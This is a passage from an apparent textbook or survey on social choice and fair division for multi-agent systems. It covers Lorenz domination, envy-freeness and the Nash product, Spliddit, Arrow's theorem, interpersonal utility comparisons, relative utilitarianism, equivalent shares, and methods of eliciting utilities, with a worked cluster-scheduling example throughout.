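Plan 2 Lorenz-dominates Plan 1, and Plan 3 Lorenz-dominates Plan 4. The test ranks no other pair, so Plans 2, 3 and 5 remain. It excludes one more plan than Pareto efficiency does, and the exclusions don't depend on p, because no rule in the power family ranks a dominated outcome above the one that dominates it. But Lorenz domination requires a common scale.

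If agents can transfer utility in any amount, they can make every Lorenz improvement through a series of Pareto improvements and Pigou-Dalton transfers. Endriss and Maudet show that this is not always possible when resources are indivisible. In their example, agent 3 holds two resources and has a utility of 10, while agents 1 and 2 have 0. Giving one resource to each of the other two would change the profile to (6, 6, 0), which Lorenz-dominates (0, 0, 10). This is not a Pareto improvement, because agent 3 would lose. Any deal between two agents would reduce the total to 7 or less, so the improvement requires a deal among all three.

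Endriss and Maudet also state a theorem that, for agents that value each item at 0 or 1 and add up the values, passing single items is enough, provided each deal is a Pareto improvement or a Pigou-Dalton transfer. The example in the previous section where A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 contradicts this. Passing a single wanted item there only swaps two agents' utilities, so trading stops at (0, 1, 2), although (1, 1, 1) is feasible and Lorenz dominates it.

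### Dividing goods with little envy

An allocation of goods is envy-free if no agent would prefer another agent's bundle to its own. Each agent compares bundles using its own utility function, so the test doesn't require comparing utilities between agents. Endriss and Maudet consider envy-freeness useful for self-interested agents that have to work together for a long time, because an agent that prefers another's bundle has a reason to leave.

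A market with equal budgets produces an envy-free and efficient allocation of divisible goods. Everyone gets the same amount of play money, and prices are such that each agent buys its favourite affordable bundle and nothing is left over. Nobody envies anyone, because each agent could have bought any other agent's bundle. If each agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on its goods, the allocations this market can produce are exactly those that maximise the product of utilities, as Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*.

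With indivisible goods, envy may be unavoidable. If two agents want the only item, whoever doesn't get it envies the other. A weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, allows envy if removing one item from the envied agent's bundle would end it. Agents can achieve this by taking turns to pick, but the result may be inefficient, since two agents might both gain by swapping one item for several.

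Caragiannis and colleagues prove that an allocation that maximises the product of utilities is both efficient and envy-free up to one good, provided each agent values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. Suppose two agents divide four items and each spreads 100 points over them.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

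The sum of utilities is largest when each item goes to the agent who gives it more points. A then gets only item 4, and the utility profile is (25, 90). A values B's bundle at 75, and still at 50 after we remove an item, so the allocation is not envy-free up to one good. If B gives A one item, A's utility doubles and B's falls by a third, so the product rises from 2,250 to 3,000. This is the largest possible product, and at the resulting profile of (50, 60) neither agent envies the other.

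The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose the product is as large as possible, but A still envies B no matter which single item we remove from B's bundle. Let a and b be the agents' utilities for their own bundles, and let E be A's value for B's bundle. Among the items in B's bundle that A values, choose the one with the smallest ratio of B's value to A's value. Let x be its value to A and y its value to B.

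- B's loss relative to A's gain is no greater for this item than for the whole bundle, so y/x ≤ b/E.
- A still envies B without the item, so a + x < E.

Multiplying the two gives y(a + x)/x < b, which rearranges to (a + x)(b − y) > ab. Moving the item to A would therefore raise the product, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as large as possible. If every allocation gives some agent zero utility, all the products are 0. The agents then give positive utility to as many agents as possible and maximise the product of those agents' utilities.

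Maximising the sum or the lowest utility doesn't guarantee envy-freeness up to one good. Even among allocations that meet this standard, the one with the highest sum or the highest minimum utility can be inefficient. The product's guarantee doesn't cover some kinds of utility function in which items are worth more or less together than separately, because there may be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free up to one good. The standard is also weak when one item matters far more than the rest. If one heir gets only the house and the other gets the furniture, removing the house ends any envy the second heir has.

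### Spliddit and computer networks

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* points out that people may let their agents join a system only if its developers can offer some guarantee of fairness. Spliddit, a not-for-profit website for dividing goods and costs, was built around such guarantees. It opened in November 2014 and had more than 90,000 users by 2019. When a group divides goods, each person spreads 1,000 points over the items.

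Spliddit's first method found the strongest fairness standard it could meet and then maximised the sum of utilities. In January 2016, a user who was dividing an inheritance with his brothers asked about a test with three people and five equally valuable items. The website had given three items to one person and one to each of the others. All complete divisions of these items have the same sum, so maximising it did not favour a more even division. Giving two people two items each and the third person one raises the product from 600 × 200 × 200 to 400 × 400 × 200. Spliddit switched to maximising the product in May 2016.

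Caragiannis and colleagues also tested the product on 1,281 divisions from the website. They compared each person's bundle with their maximin share, which is the most they could guarantee themselves by sorting the items into one bundle per person and taking the last one left. With three people, maximising the product guarantees each person only half of this share. In more than 95% of the real divisions, everyone got their full share, and nobody in any division got less than three-quarters of it. Finding the largest product is computationally hard in general, but their program solved cases with 50 people and 150 items in under 30 seconds.

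Network engineers call this rule proportional fairness. For divisible resources, if you move from the allocation with the largest product to any other, the percentage losses add up to at least as much as the percentage gains. Suppose two links in a row can each carry one unit of data per second. One user sends data across both links, and two others each use a different link. The total is largest if the long-distance user gets nothing and the others get 1 each. Leximin gives everyone ½. Maximising the product gives the long-distance user ⅓ and the others ⅔ each, partly because the long connection uses twice as much capacity per unit of data.

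### Learning to maximise the product

All these methods assume that the utilities are known. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) studies a program that has to learn them. In each round the program picks an action, possibly at random, and every agent receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its regret is the total welfare it loses compared with the best fixed strategy.

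Hossain and colleagues (2021) and Jones and colleagues (2023) found methods for maximising the product, with regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues later used the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product for N agents. It ranks fixed outcomes the same way but is much harder to learn. If nine agents get 1 and a tenth goes from 0 to 0.001, the product rises by only 0.001, while the geometric mean rises from 0 to about 0.5. A small mistake about the worst-off agent can therefore cause large regret.

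Their method's regret grows roughly as T to the power (N − 1)/N, and they prove that no method's regret can grow more slowly with T. Halving the average loss per round takes about four times as many rounds with two agents, and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

If rewards can change arbitrarily between rounds and the program receives only the results of its own actions, no method can reliably bring the average loss towards zero, even for the ordinary product. Learning becomes possible again if the program also receives, after each round, the reward that every action would have given each agent. The average loss then falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds, however many agents there are.

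These results apply the welfare function to the agents' expected rewards in each round, so a program that tosses a coin each round to decide which of two agents gets everything scores as well as one that always gives each of them half.

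## Using rankings only, and what comparing utilities would add

The utilitarian rule and leximin both need the cluster groups' utilities to be on a shared scale, but agents built by different companies are unlikely to have one. If A's agent reports 22 for its favourite plan and B's agent reports 6, A may care more about the choice, or A's developers may just have used larger numbers. The product rule needs a zero point for each agent but no common unit, and ranking rules need neither.

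### The case for rankings

An agent's ranking stays the same if its developers pick a different zero or unit for its utility scale, so nobody gains influence by reporting larger numbers. A ranking is also easier to supply, because an agent can produce one by comparing plans two at a time, even if it has no view about lotteries. Arrow, like Robbins, thought that comparing utilities between people had no meaning.

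| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Plan 5 |
| B | Plan 3 | Plan 5 | Plan 4 | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |
| C | Plan 5 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |

One way to combine these rankings is pairwise majority, in which the groups vote on two plans at a time. Plan 3 beats every other plan: Plan 4 unanimously, Plans 1 and 2 with the votes of B and C, and Plan 5 with the votes of A and B.

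The Borda count gives a plan one point each time an agent ranks another plan below it. Plan 3 gets 2 points from A, 4 from B and 3 from C, for a total of 9. Plan 5 gets 7, Plans 2 and 4 get 5 each, and Plan 1 gets 4. With either method, the groups choose the same plan as under the product rule, without having to agree on any numbers.

### Majority cycles

Pairwise majority doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose the groups have to choose a time to shut down the cluster for maintenance.

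| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
| B | Afternoon | Night | Morning |
| C | Night | Morning | Afternoon |

A and C prefer morning to afternoon, A and B prefer afternoon to night, and B and C prefer night to morning. Whatever time the groups choose, two of the three would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

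If the groups vote in two rounds, with the winner of the first round facing the remaining option, the result depends on the order, so whoever sets the order decides the result. Starting with morning against afternoon leads to night, starting with afternoon against night leads to morning, and starting with night against morning leads to afternoon. The Borda count doesn't settle the choice either, because all three times get 3 points.

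Across 37 empirical studies of 265 elections, researchers found 25 cycles, or about 9%. Cycles seem more common in small bodies such as parliaments than in large electorates.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite in either direction. The four efficient cluster plans fit this pattern. In the order 1, 2, 3, 5, A's utility falls all the way, B's rises until Plan 3 and then falls, and C's rises all the way. The groups' favourites are Plans 1, 3 and 5, and Plan 3, the middle one, wins every vote. No order of the maintenance times fits the pattern.

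### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether some other ranking rule could avoid these problems. The rule has to produce a consistent ranking of all the outcomes, with ties allowed. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives the conditions as follows:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces a group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. Pairwise majority fails because of cycles.
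- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two outcomes depends only on how the agents rank those two. Nash's condition of the same name is different. It concerns which options are available, while Arrow's concerns which preferences the group may take into account.
- **Pareto.** If every agent prefers one outcome to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no agent whose preference the group always follows, regardless of what the others want.

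Arrow's theorem is that with at least three outcomes and a finite number of agents, no rule meets all four conditions.

We can prove this with the maintenance example. A coalition of agents is decisive for outcome X over outcome Y if the group prefers X to Y when every member of the coalition prefers X and everyone else prefers Y.

1. **A coalition that is decisive for one pair of outcomes is decisive for every pair.** Suppose a coalition is decisive for morning over afternoon. Let its members rank morning first, afternoon second and night third, and let everyone else put afternoon first. The group ranks morning above afternoon because the coalition is decisive, and afternoon above night because everyone does. It must therefore rank morning above night. We assumed nothing about how the other agents rank morning against night, so by independence the coalition gets its way on that pair whatever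 the others think. Similar steps cover all the other pairs.
2. **Any decisive coalition with two or more members contains a smaller one.** Split the coalition into two parts. Give the first part A's ranking from the table, the second part B's, and everyone outside the coalition C's. Both parts prefer afternoon to night, so the group does too. If the group ranks morning above night, the first part has prevailed against everyone else and is decisive alone. If it doesn't, it must rank afternoon above morning, which only the second part prefers, so the second part is decisive alone.

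By the Pareto condition, all the agents together are decisive. Repeating the second step leaves a single decisive agent, who is a dictator.

The Borda count violates independence. If the cluster groups choose only between Plans 3 and 5, Plan 3 gets 2 points and Plan 5 gets 1. Now suppose someone proposes Plan 6, with a utility profile of (−95, −94, 4.5). It is worse than Plan 5 for every group, so nobody would seriously consider it. But C ranks it between Plans 5 and 3, while A and B rank it last. Plan 5 now gets 2 points from C instead of 1, and Plans 3 and 5 tie at 4 points each, although no group has changed its mind about either of them. (Agents can also gain by misreporting their rankings, which a later section covers.)

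### What rankings leave out

The usual complaint about ranking rules is that they ignore how strongly anyone feels. If Plans 1 and 2 were worth 2,200 and 2,000 to A instead of 22 and 20, no group's ranking would change. The groups would still choose Plan 3 over Plan 2, and A would lose 1,990 while B gained 4 and C gained 2.

Rankings also don't show who is badly off. Suppose the groups divide 12 hours of computing time by majority vote. If C has 10 hours and the others have 1 each, A and B can vote to take some of C's. If A and B have 5 each and C has 2, they can vote to take both of C's. A and B prefer the change and C opposes it in both cases, so pairwise majority approves both. Anyone who wants to allow the first change and forbid the second needs to compare the groups' utility levels.

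Roberts suggests how an ordinalist could answer the complaint about strength of feeling. If we know only an agent's ranking, we have no reason to think the step from its fifth choice to its fourth is larger or smaller than the step from its second to its first. A utilitarian could therefore treat every step as equal for every agent and add them up, which gives the Borda count. On this view, the Borda count is an estimate of the sum of utilities, but the estimate can be poor (a later section covers how much welfare a group can lose by relying on it). For the cluster, the Borda count selects Plan 3, although Plan 2 has the largest actual sum.

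A group that also knows who is better off than whom can estimate utilities differently, using a method Roberts attributes to Sen. It ranks every agent's position under every plan in one list, from lowest to highest, and uses each position's place in the list as its utility. For the cluster, B's and C's positions under Plan 1 are the lowest and count as 0, and A's position under Plan 1 is the highest and counts as 9. Plan 3 has the largest total, 15, followed by Plan 5 with 12.

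### When the unit decides the plan

If the groups do use utilities, they have to settle on units, because C's developers could multiply all of C's utilities by 10 without affecting C's preferences.

| Rule | Choice with C's original unit | Choice after multiplying C's utilities by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Plan 2 | Plan 5 |
| Leximin | Plan 5 | Plan 3 |
| Product | Plan 3 | Plan 3 |
| Pairwise majority | Plan 3 | Plan 3 |
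| Borda count | Plan 3 | Plan 3 |

The sum for Plan 5 rises to 60, while Plan 3 has 56 and Plan 2 has 42. The leximin result changes because C is no longer the worst-off group under Plan 3. The lowest utility there is now B's 6, which is higher than the 5 that A and B get under Plan 5.

An ordinalist concludes that the sum and leximin depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, but the choice is arbitrary only if we cannot compare what C's numbers are worth to C with what A's are worth to A. Roberts distinguishes between two reasons for leaving such comparisons out: they are meaningless, as Robbins's followers thought, or they make sense but we lack the information. In the second case, a group can use whatever it does know. Sen's example is that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost. Few people would doubt this, though nobody can measure the amounts.

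A cautious group can rank one plan above another only if the sum of utilities is larger on every scale it considers possible. Suppose the groups know that no one's unit is worth more than 1.5 times anyone else's. If they move from Plan 3 to Plan 2, A gains 10, while B and C together lose 6, which is at most 9 in A's units. Plan 2 is still better, and it also ranks above the other three plans. If one unit could be worth twice another, the loss could be as high as 12, and the groups couldn't rank Plans 2 and 3. The less they know about the scales, the fewer plans they can rank, and if they know nothing, they can use only the Pareto criterion.

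### Which comparisons allow which rules

In 1970, Sen extended Arrow's framework to rules that take utility functions instead of rankings. The group decides which comparisons between agents are meaningful, then requires the rule to give the same ranking whenever two sets of utility functions agree on all of those comparisons. Nebel (2024) notes that under some of these requirements, a rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions.

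The table follows Roberts's account of which rules remain. It assumes Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities, and anonymity.

| What the group can compare between agents | Changes of scale that make no difference | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each agent's zero and unit can change separately | None |
| Gains and losses only | Each agent's zero can change separately, but the unit changes for everyone | The sum |
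| Levels only | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | The utility at one position, such as the lowest, the median or the highest |
| Gains, losses and levels | The zero and the unit change for everyone together | The rules in the two rows above, and combinations such as a sum weighted by position |
| Ratios too | Only the unit changes, for everyone together | All of these, and others such as the product and other power rules |

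Without anonymity, a group that can compare only gains and losses may also use a weighted sum. If it can compare only levels, a minimal concern for equality rules out judging outcomes by any position except the lowest, which leaves maximin. These results don't cover ties, so they also allow leximin, which breaks the ties in maximin.

Utilities that come from lotteries don't avoid Arrow's theorem if the group can't compare them between agents. When the group ranks two outcomes, independence lets it use only each agent's utilities for those two. If A's zero and unit are arbitrary, we can replace A's utilities of 20 and 10 with any other two numbers in the same order, such as 1 and 0. The group therefore learns only which outcome A prefers, as it would from a ranking.

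The product rule doesn't need a common unit, but in bargaining it violates independence if the disagreement point counts as one of the outcomes. The rule uses that point whenever it compares two other outcomes. When A's outside option rose to 9 in the earlier example, the groups switched from Plan 3 to Plan 2, although nobody's utility for either plan had changed.

To use the sum, the group needs to know more than the order of the agents' gains and losses by size. Moving from Plan 3 to Plan 2 gives A 10, while B loses 4 and C loses 2. If A gained only 5, the order would be the same, with A's gain the largest and C's loss the smallest, but the sum would fall by 1 instead of rising by 4. Roberts proves that if a group knows only the order of gains and losses for the two outcomes it is comparing, the only rule that meets Arrow's conditions gives equal weight to two agents and none to the others.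 In a group of two, this means the agent with more at stake decides.

Other outcomes can supply the missing information. Suppose another plan would give B 8, and B's gain from 6 to 8 would be as large as C's loss. B's and C's losses together then equal a drop from 8 to 2 for B, which the group can compare directly with A's gain. A utilitarian group that measures gains this way is using preferences about a plan that isn't under discussion. Arrow's independence condition forbids this, but Sen's version allows it because the group has the utility numbers before it compares plans.

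Comparing both gains and levels gives the group more freedom in choosing a rule, but the rule still can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. If two agents consider (8, 14) as good as (10, 10), they must also consider (9, 12) and (6, 18) as good as (10, 10), because changing the zero and unit of their common utility scale turns the first comparison into the others. For example, a rule that weights the lower utility by ⅔ and the higher by ⅓ gives all four profiles a score of 10.

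### A list of permitted rules for AI decision-makers

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) apply these results to an AI system that makes public decisions such as setting tax rates. They call the system aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise expected social welfare over time. To define social welfare, they list the rules that each kind of comparison permits, citing Roberts (1980).

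Berdoz and Wattenhofer's list agrees with Roberts's account when the group can compare nothing and when it can compare only gains and losses, but the other entries are incomplete. When the group can compare only utility levels, they include the lowest and the highest utility, but any other position in the order from lowest to highest also qualifies, including the median. The median utilities for Plans 1 to 5 are 0, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so a group that used the median would choose Plan 3.

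When both gains and levels can be compared, Berdoz and Wattenhofer list only the lowest utility, the highest utility and the sum. Roberts reports that narrowing the list this far requires a further condition, separability, which Moulin calls independence of unconcerned agents. Berdoz and Wattenhofer refer to "additional small technical assumptions", but separability excludes a large class of rules. For example, one rule it excludes gives the lowest utility in the cluster a weight of 3, the middle one 2 and the highest 1. The five plans then score 22, 30, 34, 26 and 30, so Plan 3 wins. This rule meets every condition that Berdoz and Wattenhofer state for their list, but it isn't on it.

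They also reverse a chain of implications. A rule whose ranking survives separate changes to each agent's scale must also survive the same change to everyone's scale, but the converse doesn't hold. For instance, the ranking by sum stays the same when everyone's unit changes together, but it can change when only C's unit does. Their theorems about AI policies start from a given power rule, so these mistakes don't affect the theorems. But a designer who relied on the list to choose a rule would miss some reasonable options.

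### Real changes and changes of unit

Morreau and Weymark (2016) object to the framework itself in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*. They think a rule should give the same ranking after a change of unit. But a welfare function that receives only numbers can't distinguish a change of unit from a real change in people's lives, a problem Sen pointed out in 1977.

In their example, two people have utilities of (40, 70) under option x and (50, 50) under option y. The group prefers x, which has the larger sum, but it gives priority to the worst-off whenever anyone falls below a threshold, say 30. If everyone's welfare then halves, the utilities become (20, 35) and (25, 25), and the group prefers y. Suppose it now switches to a unit half as large, which returns the numbers to (40, 70) and (50, 50). The new unit doesn't change anyone's welfare, so the group should still prefer y.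 But Sen's framework requires the same numbers to produce the same ranking, so the group must prefer x, as it did at the start.

Morreau and Weymark solve this by giving the rule both the numbers and the scale they are on. The threshold is then 30 on the old scale and 60 on the new one, so the group can follow its policy consistently. This allows more rules than the table does, including some that give more weight to inequality when people are poor. Designers therefore have a reason to record what each agent's numbers measure. But this doesn't help the group find a common scale, which it still needs before it can say that two people are below the same threshold.

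### Scaling every agent from 0 to 1

A common proposal is to scale each agent's utility so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1, and then add up the scaled utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave this rule its name. Lemaître's team used a similar convention for the Pléiades satellites.

For the cluster, A's utilities run from 5 to 22, B's from 0 to 6 and C's from 0 to 5. After scaling, Plan 3 has a sum of about 2.09, Plan 5 has 1.83 and Plan 2 has 1.62, so the groups choose Plan 3. Multiplying C's utilities by 10 no longer makes a difference, nor does adding a constant to them.

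Dhillon and Mertens derive the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over lotteries. They mainly change independence, letting the group's ranking of two outcomes depend on how strongly the agents prefer one to the other. Karni and Weymark derive the same rule by adding to Harsanyi's axioms a requirement of impartiality for cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

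Impartiality doesn't determine when two preferences are equally strong, though. Relative utilitarianism measures strength against each agent's own best and worst outcomes, so the available options affect the comparison. Suppose the groups are choosing only between Plans 3 and 5, and then someone adds Plan 6, which is worse than Plan 5 for all of them.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 3, before adding Plan 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
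| Plan 5, before adding Plan 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Plan 3, after adding Plan 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Plan 5, after adding Plan 6 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 | 2.94 |

Before Plan 6 is added, the difference between the two plans is each group's entire range. Plan 6 extends A's range from 5 to 105 and B's from 1 to 100, so the same difference becomes a small fraction of their ranges. C's range stays at 1 because Plan 6 falls between the other two plans for C. The groups therefore switch to Plan 5, C's favourite, which gives C a reason to propose Plan 6. Adding Plan 6 to the full list of five original plans has the same effect, with Plan 5 leading by 2.84 to 2.70.

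Dhillon and Mertens would accept this dependence. They argue that if comparisons between people are to rest on preferences alone, we must drop independence, because we can tell how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another only by considering other outcomes too. A group can prevent manipulation by fixing the best and worst reference outcomes before anyone proposes a plan. But it must then decide whether to include an outcome as bad as Plan 6, and that decision determines whether Plan 3 or Plan 5 wins.

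Scaling everyone's utilities to the same range can also hide how much each person has at stake. Suppose two people are choosing between a morning and an afternoon meeting. One slightly prefers the morning, but a morning meeting would make the other miss a hospital appointment. On a scale from 0 to 1, each person's preferred time gets 1 and the other time gets 0, so the two times tie when the utilities are added. *Fair Utilitarianism*, a paper on how to measure utilities so that they can be added, comments that scaling from 0 to 1 has appeared in the literature many times and that critics have attacked it almost as often.

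### Comparing resources instead of utilities

Fleurbaey (2007), in *Social Choice and Just Institutions*, argues that a group can rank outcomes fairly from individual preferences without comparing utilities, provided the demands on the social choice rule are reasonable. He thinks Arrow got his negative result by demanding too much of the rule. He therefore rejects the assumption behind most of this debate, that a group must either compare utilities or accept Arrow's result.

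When outcomes are divisions of resources, the group can again relax independence, this time by asking what share of the resources each agent would consider just as good as what it has. The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed this idea of an equivalent share in 1978, and Fleurbaey has defended a ranking based on it. The group prefers the division in which the smallest equivalent share is largest.

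Suppose A and B divide 12 daytime hours and 12 night hours on a computer. A would give up three night hours for one daytime hour, and B would give up three daytime hours for one night hour.

| Division | A's equivalent share of everything | B's equivalent share of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of both kinds | ½ | ½ |
| A gets all the daytime hours, B all the night hours | ¾ | ¾ |
| A gets all the daytime hours and 4 night hours, B gets 8 night hours | ⅚ | ½ |

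In the second row, A is as happy with 12 daytime hours as with three-quarters of everything (9 hours of each kind), because A would trade the 9 night hours for 3 daytime ones. Likewise, B is as happy with 12 night hours as with three-quarters of everything. The smallest share is larger in this division than in any other, so the group chooses it. Multiplying B's utilities by 10, or squaring them, doesn't change the shares, because they depend only on what each agent considers equally good.

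This also avoids two problems that arose with leximin. First, an agent that gets little satisfaction from each hour has no claim to extra hours, since the group compares what the agents hold and not how satisfied they are. Second, the group doesn't need to impose the same trade-off between kinds of resource on everyone, which Moulin objected to in an index of primary goods. Each agent's own preferences determine what share its mixture of hours is equivalent to. Envy-freeness has the same advantages, but it only separates divisions with envy from those without, whereas equivalent shares rank all divisions.

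Fleurbaey adds that such rankings can guide the design of second-best institutions, for cases where a planner can't bring about the ideal division. Economists had generally thought designing them required comparing utilities.

However, the method needs a standard for measuring shares, and the result can depend heavily on which one the group uses. Suppose the group instead measures each agent's share by how many daytime hours alone would be as good for that agent. If A has the 12 daytime hours and B has the 12 night hours, A's figure is 12 and B's is 36, so B now looks much better off. To make the figures equal, the group has to give A 7.2 of the night hours and leave B with 4.8. Measuring by a share of everything is less one-sided, but the group must still defend that choice as fair.

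Roberts discusses a similar method that uses money. For each person, it finds the income that would leave them as well off as they are now if they were in a benchmark situation, such as good health. A group can then add up these incomes or give priority to the lowest. But someone who thinks a dollar means different things to different people will object to comparing the incomes, and the choice of benchmark can affect the answer.

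Equivalent shares are also useful only when each agent gets its own part of what the group is dividing. The three groups that disagree about maintenance all get the same shutdown, so they have no shares to compare.

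## Where an agent's utility function comes from

The utilitarian, leximin and Nash product rules all need utilities as numbers, and the cluster example supplied them. In practice, a designer has to get these numbers by asking the principals, observing what they do or choosing a measure for them. These methods can give different numbers for the same person, so the choice of method can change which plan the group adopts.

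### Choices between gambles

The standard gamble is an interview method based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of utility. Suppose a research group is waiting for the results of a computing job, which could arrive before a conference deadline, a week late or never. The group's agent gives on-time results a utility of 1 and no results a utility of 0. To find the utility of late results, it asks the group to choose between late results for certain and a gamble between the other two outcomes.

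| Chance of on-time results in the gamble | The group's choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | Late results for certain |
| 90% | The gamble |
| 70% | Late results for certain |
| 80% | No preference |

Late results therefore have a utility of 0.8. The agent can now judge options it never asked about. A schedule with a 60% chance of on-time results, a 30% chance of late ones and a 10% chance of none has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84, so the agent should prefer it to late results for certain.

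The procedure assumes that people's answers fit a utility function, and often they don't. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that 80% of their participants preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If 4,000 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 3,000 has a utility above 0.8 and the second implies that it is below 0.8, so no single utility for 3,000 fits both choices. People seem to give extra weight to certainty, so an interview that always offers a certain outcome will tend to overstate the utility of outcomes in the middle.

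### Willingness to pay

Agents that trade for money need a price for each outcome, so a designer might ask each principal the most they would pay for it. The answers are all in the same unit, but they depend on the principal's wealth as well as need.

Suppose two principals want the same hour on a computer. One has €1,000 and the other €10,000. Assume that the utility of money is its natural logarithm for both, so losing a tenth of their money would hurt them equally, and that the hour would raise either one's utility by 0.1. A principal with wealth w will pay up to the amount b for which

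ln(w) − ln(w − b) = 0.1

This is about 9.5% of w, so the poorer principal's agent can bid up to €95 and the richer one's up to €952. The richer principal gets the hour although both need it equally, and this allocation also maximizes the sum of bids. The poorer principal would have to need the hour about 30 times as much to match the richer one's bid.

The price also depends on who owns the hour at the start. If the hour is worth 3 units of utility to the poorer principal, they would pay at most €950 to buy it but would not sell it for less than about €19,000.

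Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues acknowledge in *Welfare Engineering in Practice* that models of trade with side payments often assume agents are "infinitely rich". They suggest treating money as one more limited resource, so that agents can't pay more than they hold. For example, a society with €1,000 could have 100 one-euro pieces and 90 ten-euro pieces for its agents to exchange. However, each euro still adds 1 to the utility of whoever has it, so the model treats a euro as equally important to rich and poor. Equal budgets of play money, like Spliddit's points, remove the effect of wealth, but they hide differences in need, as scaling utilities from 0 to 1 does.

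### Measures set by the designer

A designer can instead choose a measure that suits the task. Moulin defends this for small problems, in which the group is deciding about only a few goods. In his earlier examples, utility was the negative of a household's distance from the town's new facility, or the amount of a compound that someone's body made from vitamins. Distance is a matter of fact, and the amount of a vitamin that someone needs largely is too. But he thinks a taste for cake or art can't be measured on a common scale.

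This approach assumes we can measure how a decision affects someone without considering the rest of their life. If utility is measured by distance from a swimming pool, a household gets the same utility whether or not anyone in it can swim.

The assumption is safest when the designer also controls the agents. Chevaleyre and colleagues describe software agents that patrol a territory. Each agent is responsible for certain places, and its utility is how well it patrols them. The agents exchange places to improve their patrols. They have no prior preferences that this measure could misrepresent. On an auction site or a shared satellite, the designer controls only the rules, and the users decide their agents' goals.

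A convenient measure can also favour some principals by accident. Suppose the cluster groups measure utility by the number of completed jobs, and there are ten hours to allocate. A has ten one-hour jobs and B has one ten-hour job. The sum of utilities is largest if A gets all the time, but B could reverse this by dividing the same work into 20 half-hour jobs.

Rawls's primary goods, such as health and income, are a measure of this kind for a whole society, but who counts as worst off depends on how the index weights each good. Suppose one person scores 8 for health and 3 for income, while another scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, their totals are 11 and 12, so the first person has priority under leximin. If health counts double, the totals are 19 and 16, and the second person has priority.

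### Inference from behaviour

People can often do something well, such as driving a car, without being able to describe what they are aiming for. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer their aims from their actions. It represents those aims as a reward function, which gives a number to each step. The utility of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, sometimes with less weight on later ones. An observer records what someone does in different situations and looks for a reward function under which this behaviour has the highest utility.

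Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Excluding that function still leaves many others. For example, if a courier drives from a depot through a town to a customer every day, and has nowhere to stop on the way, the trips fit a reward for reaching the town as well as a reward for reaching the customer.

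| | Depot to town | Town to customer | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | −1 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| Function 2 | 9 | −11 | 5 | 3 |

Staying at the depot earns 0, so both functions explain why the courier makes the trip. If the town opened a car park, stopping there would earn −1 under Function 1, so it would be better to continue. Under Function 2, stopping would earn 9, so an agent that had learned this function would park in the town and never deliver the parcel. The observer can't tell which function is right without seeing the courier in a situation where the best action under one differs from the best action under the other.

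Behaviour also depends on beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues studied the decisions of language models in simplified medical cases. If p is the probability that a patient is ill, diagnosing illness has a lower expected cost than diagnosing health when

p × (cost of missing an illness) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient as ill. If it puts the probability of illness at 20%, it must treat a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it puts the probability at 60%, the diagnosis makes sense even if it treats a missed illness as slightly less bad. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for the probability separately, then found the weights on the two errors that best explained its decisions.

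In tests on four kinds of diagnosis, including heart disease and diabetes, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta were fairly but not completely consistent. All of them struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions, and to adopt different costs when a user specified them. So an agent may not act on its principal's utility function even when it is told what that function is.

People's mistakes also make it hard to infer what they want from what they do. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that an observer can't separate people's aims from their errors even by favouring simple explanations, and so has to add assumptions about how people go wrong.

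### Pairwise comparisons

An agent can also ask its principal to compare outcomes two at a time and then fit utilities to the answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone chooses X over Y is

P(X over Y) = e^u(X) / (e^u(X) + e^u(Y))

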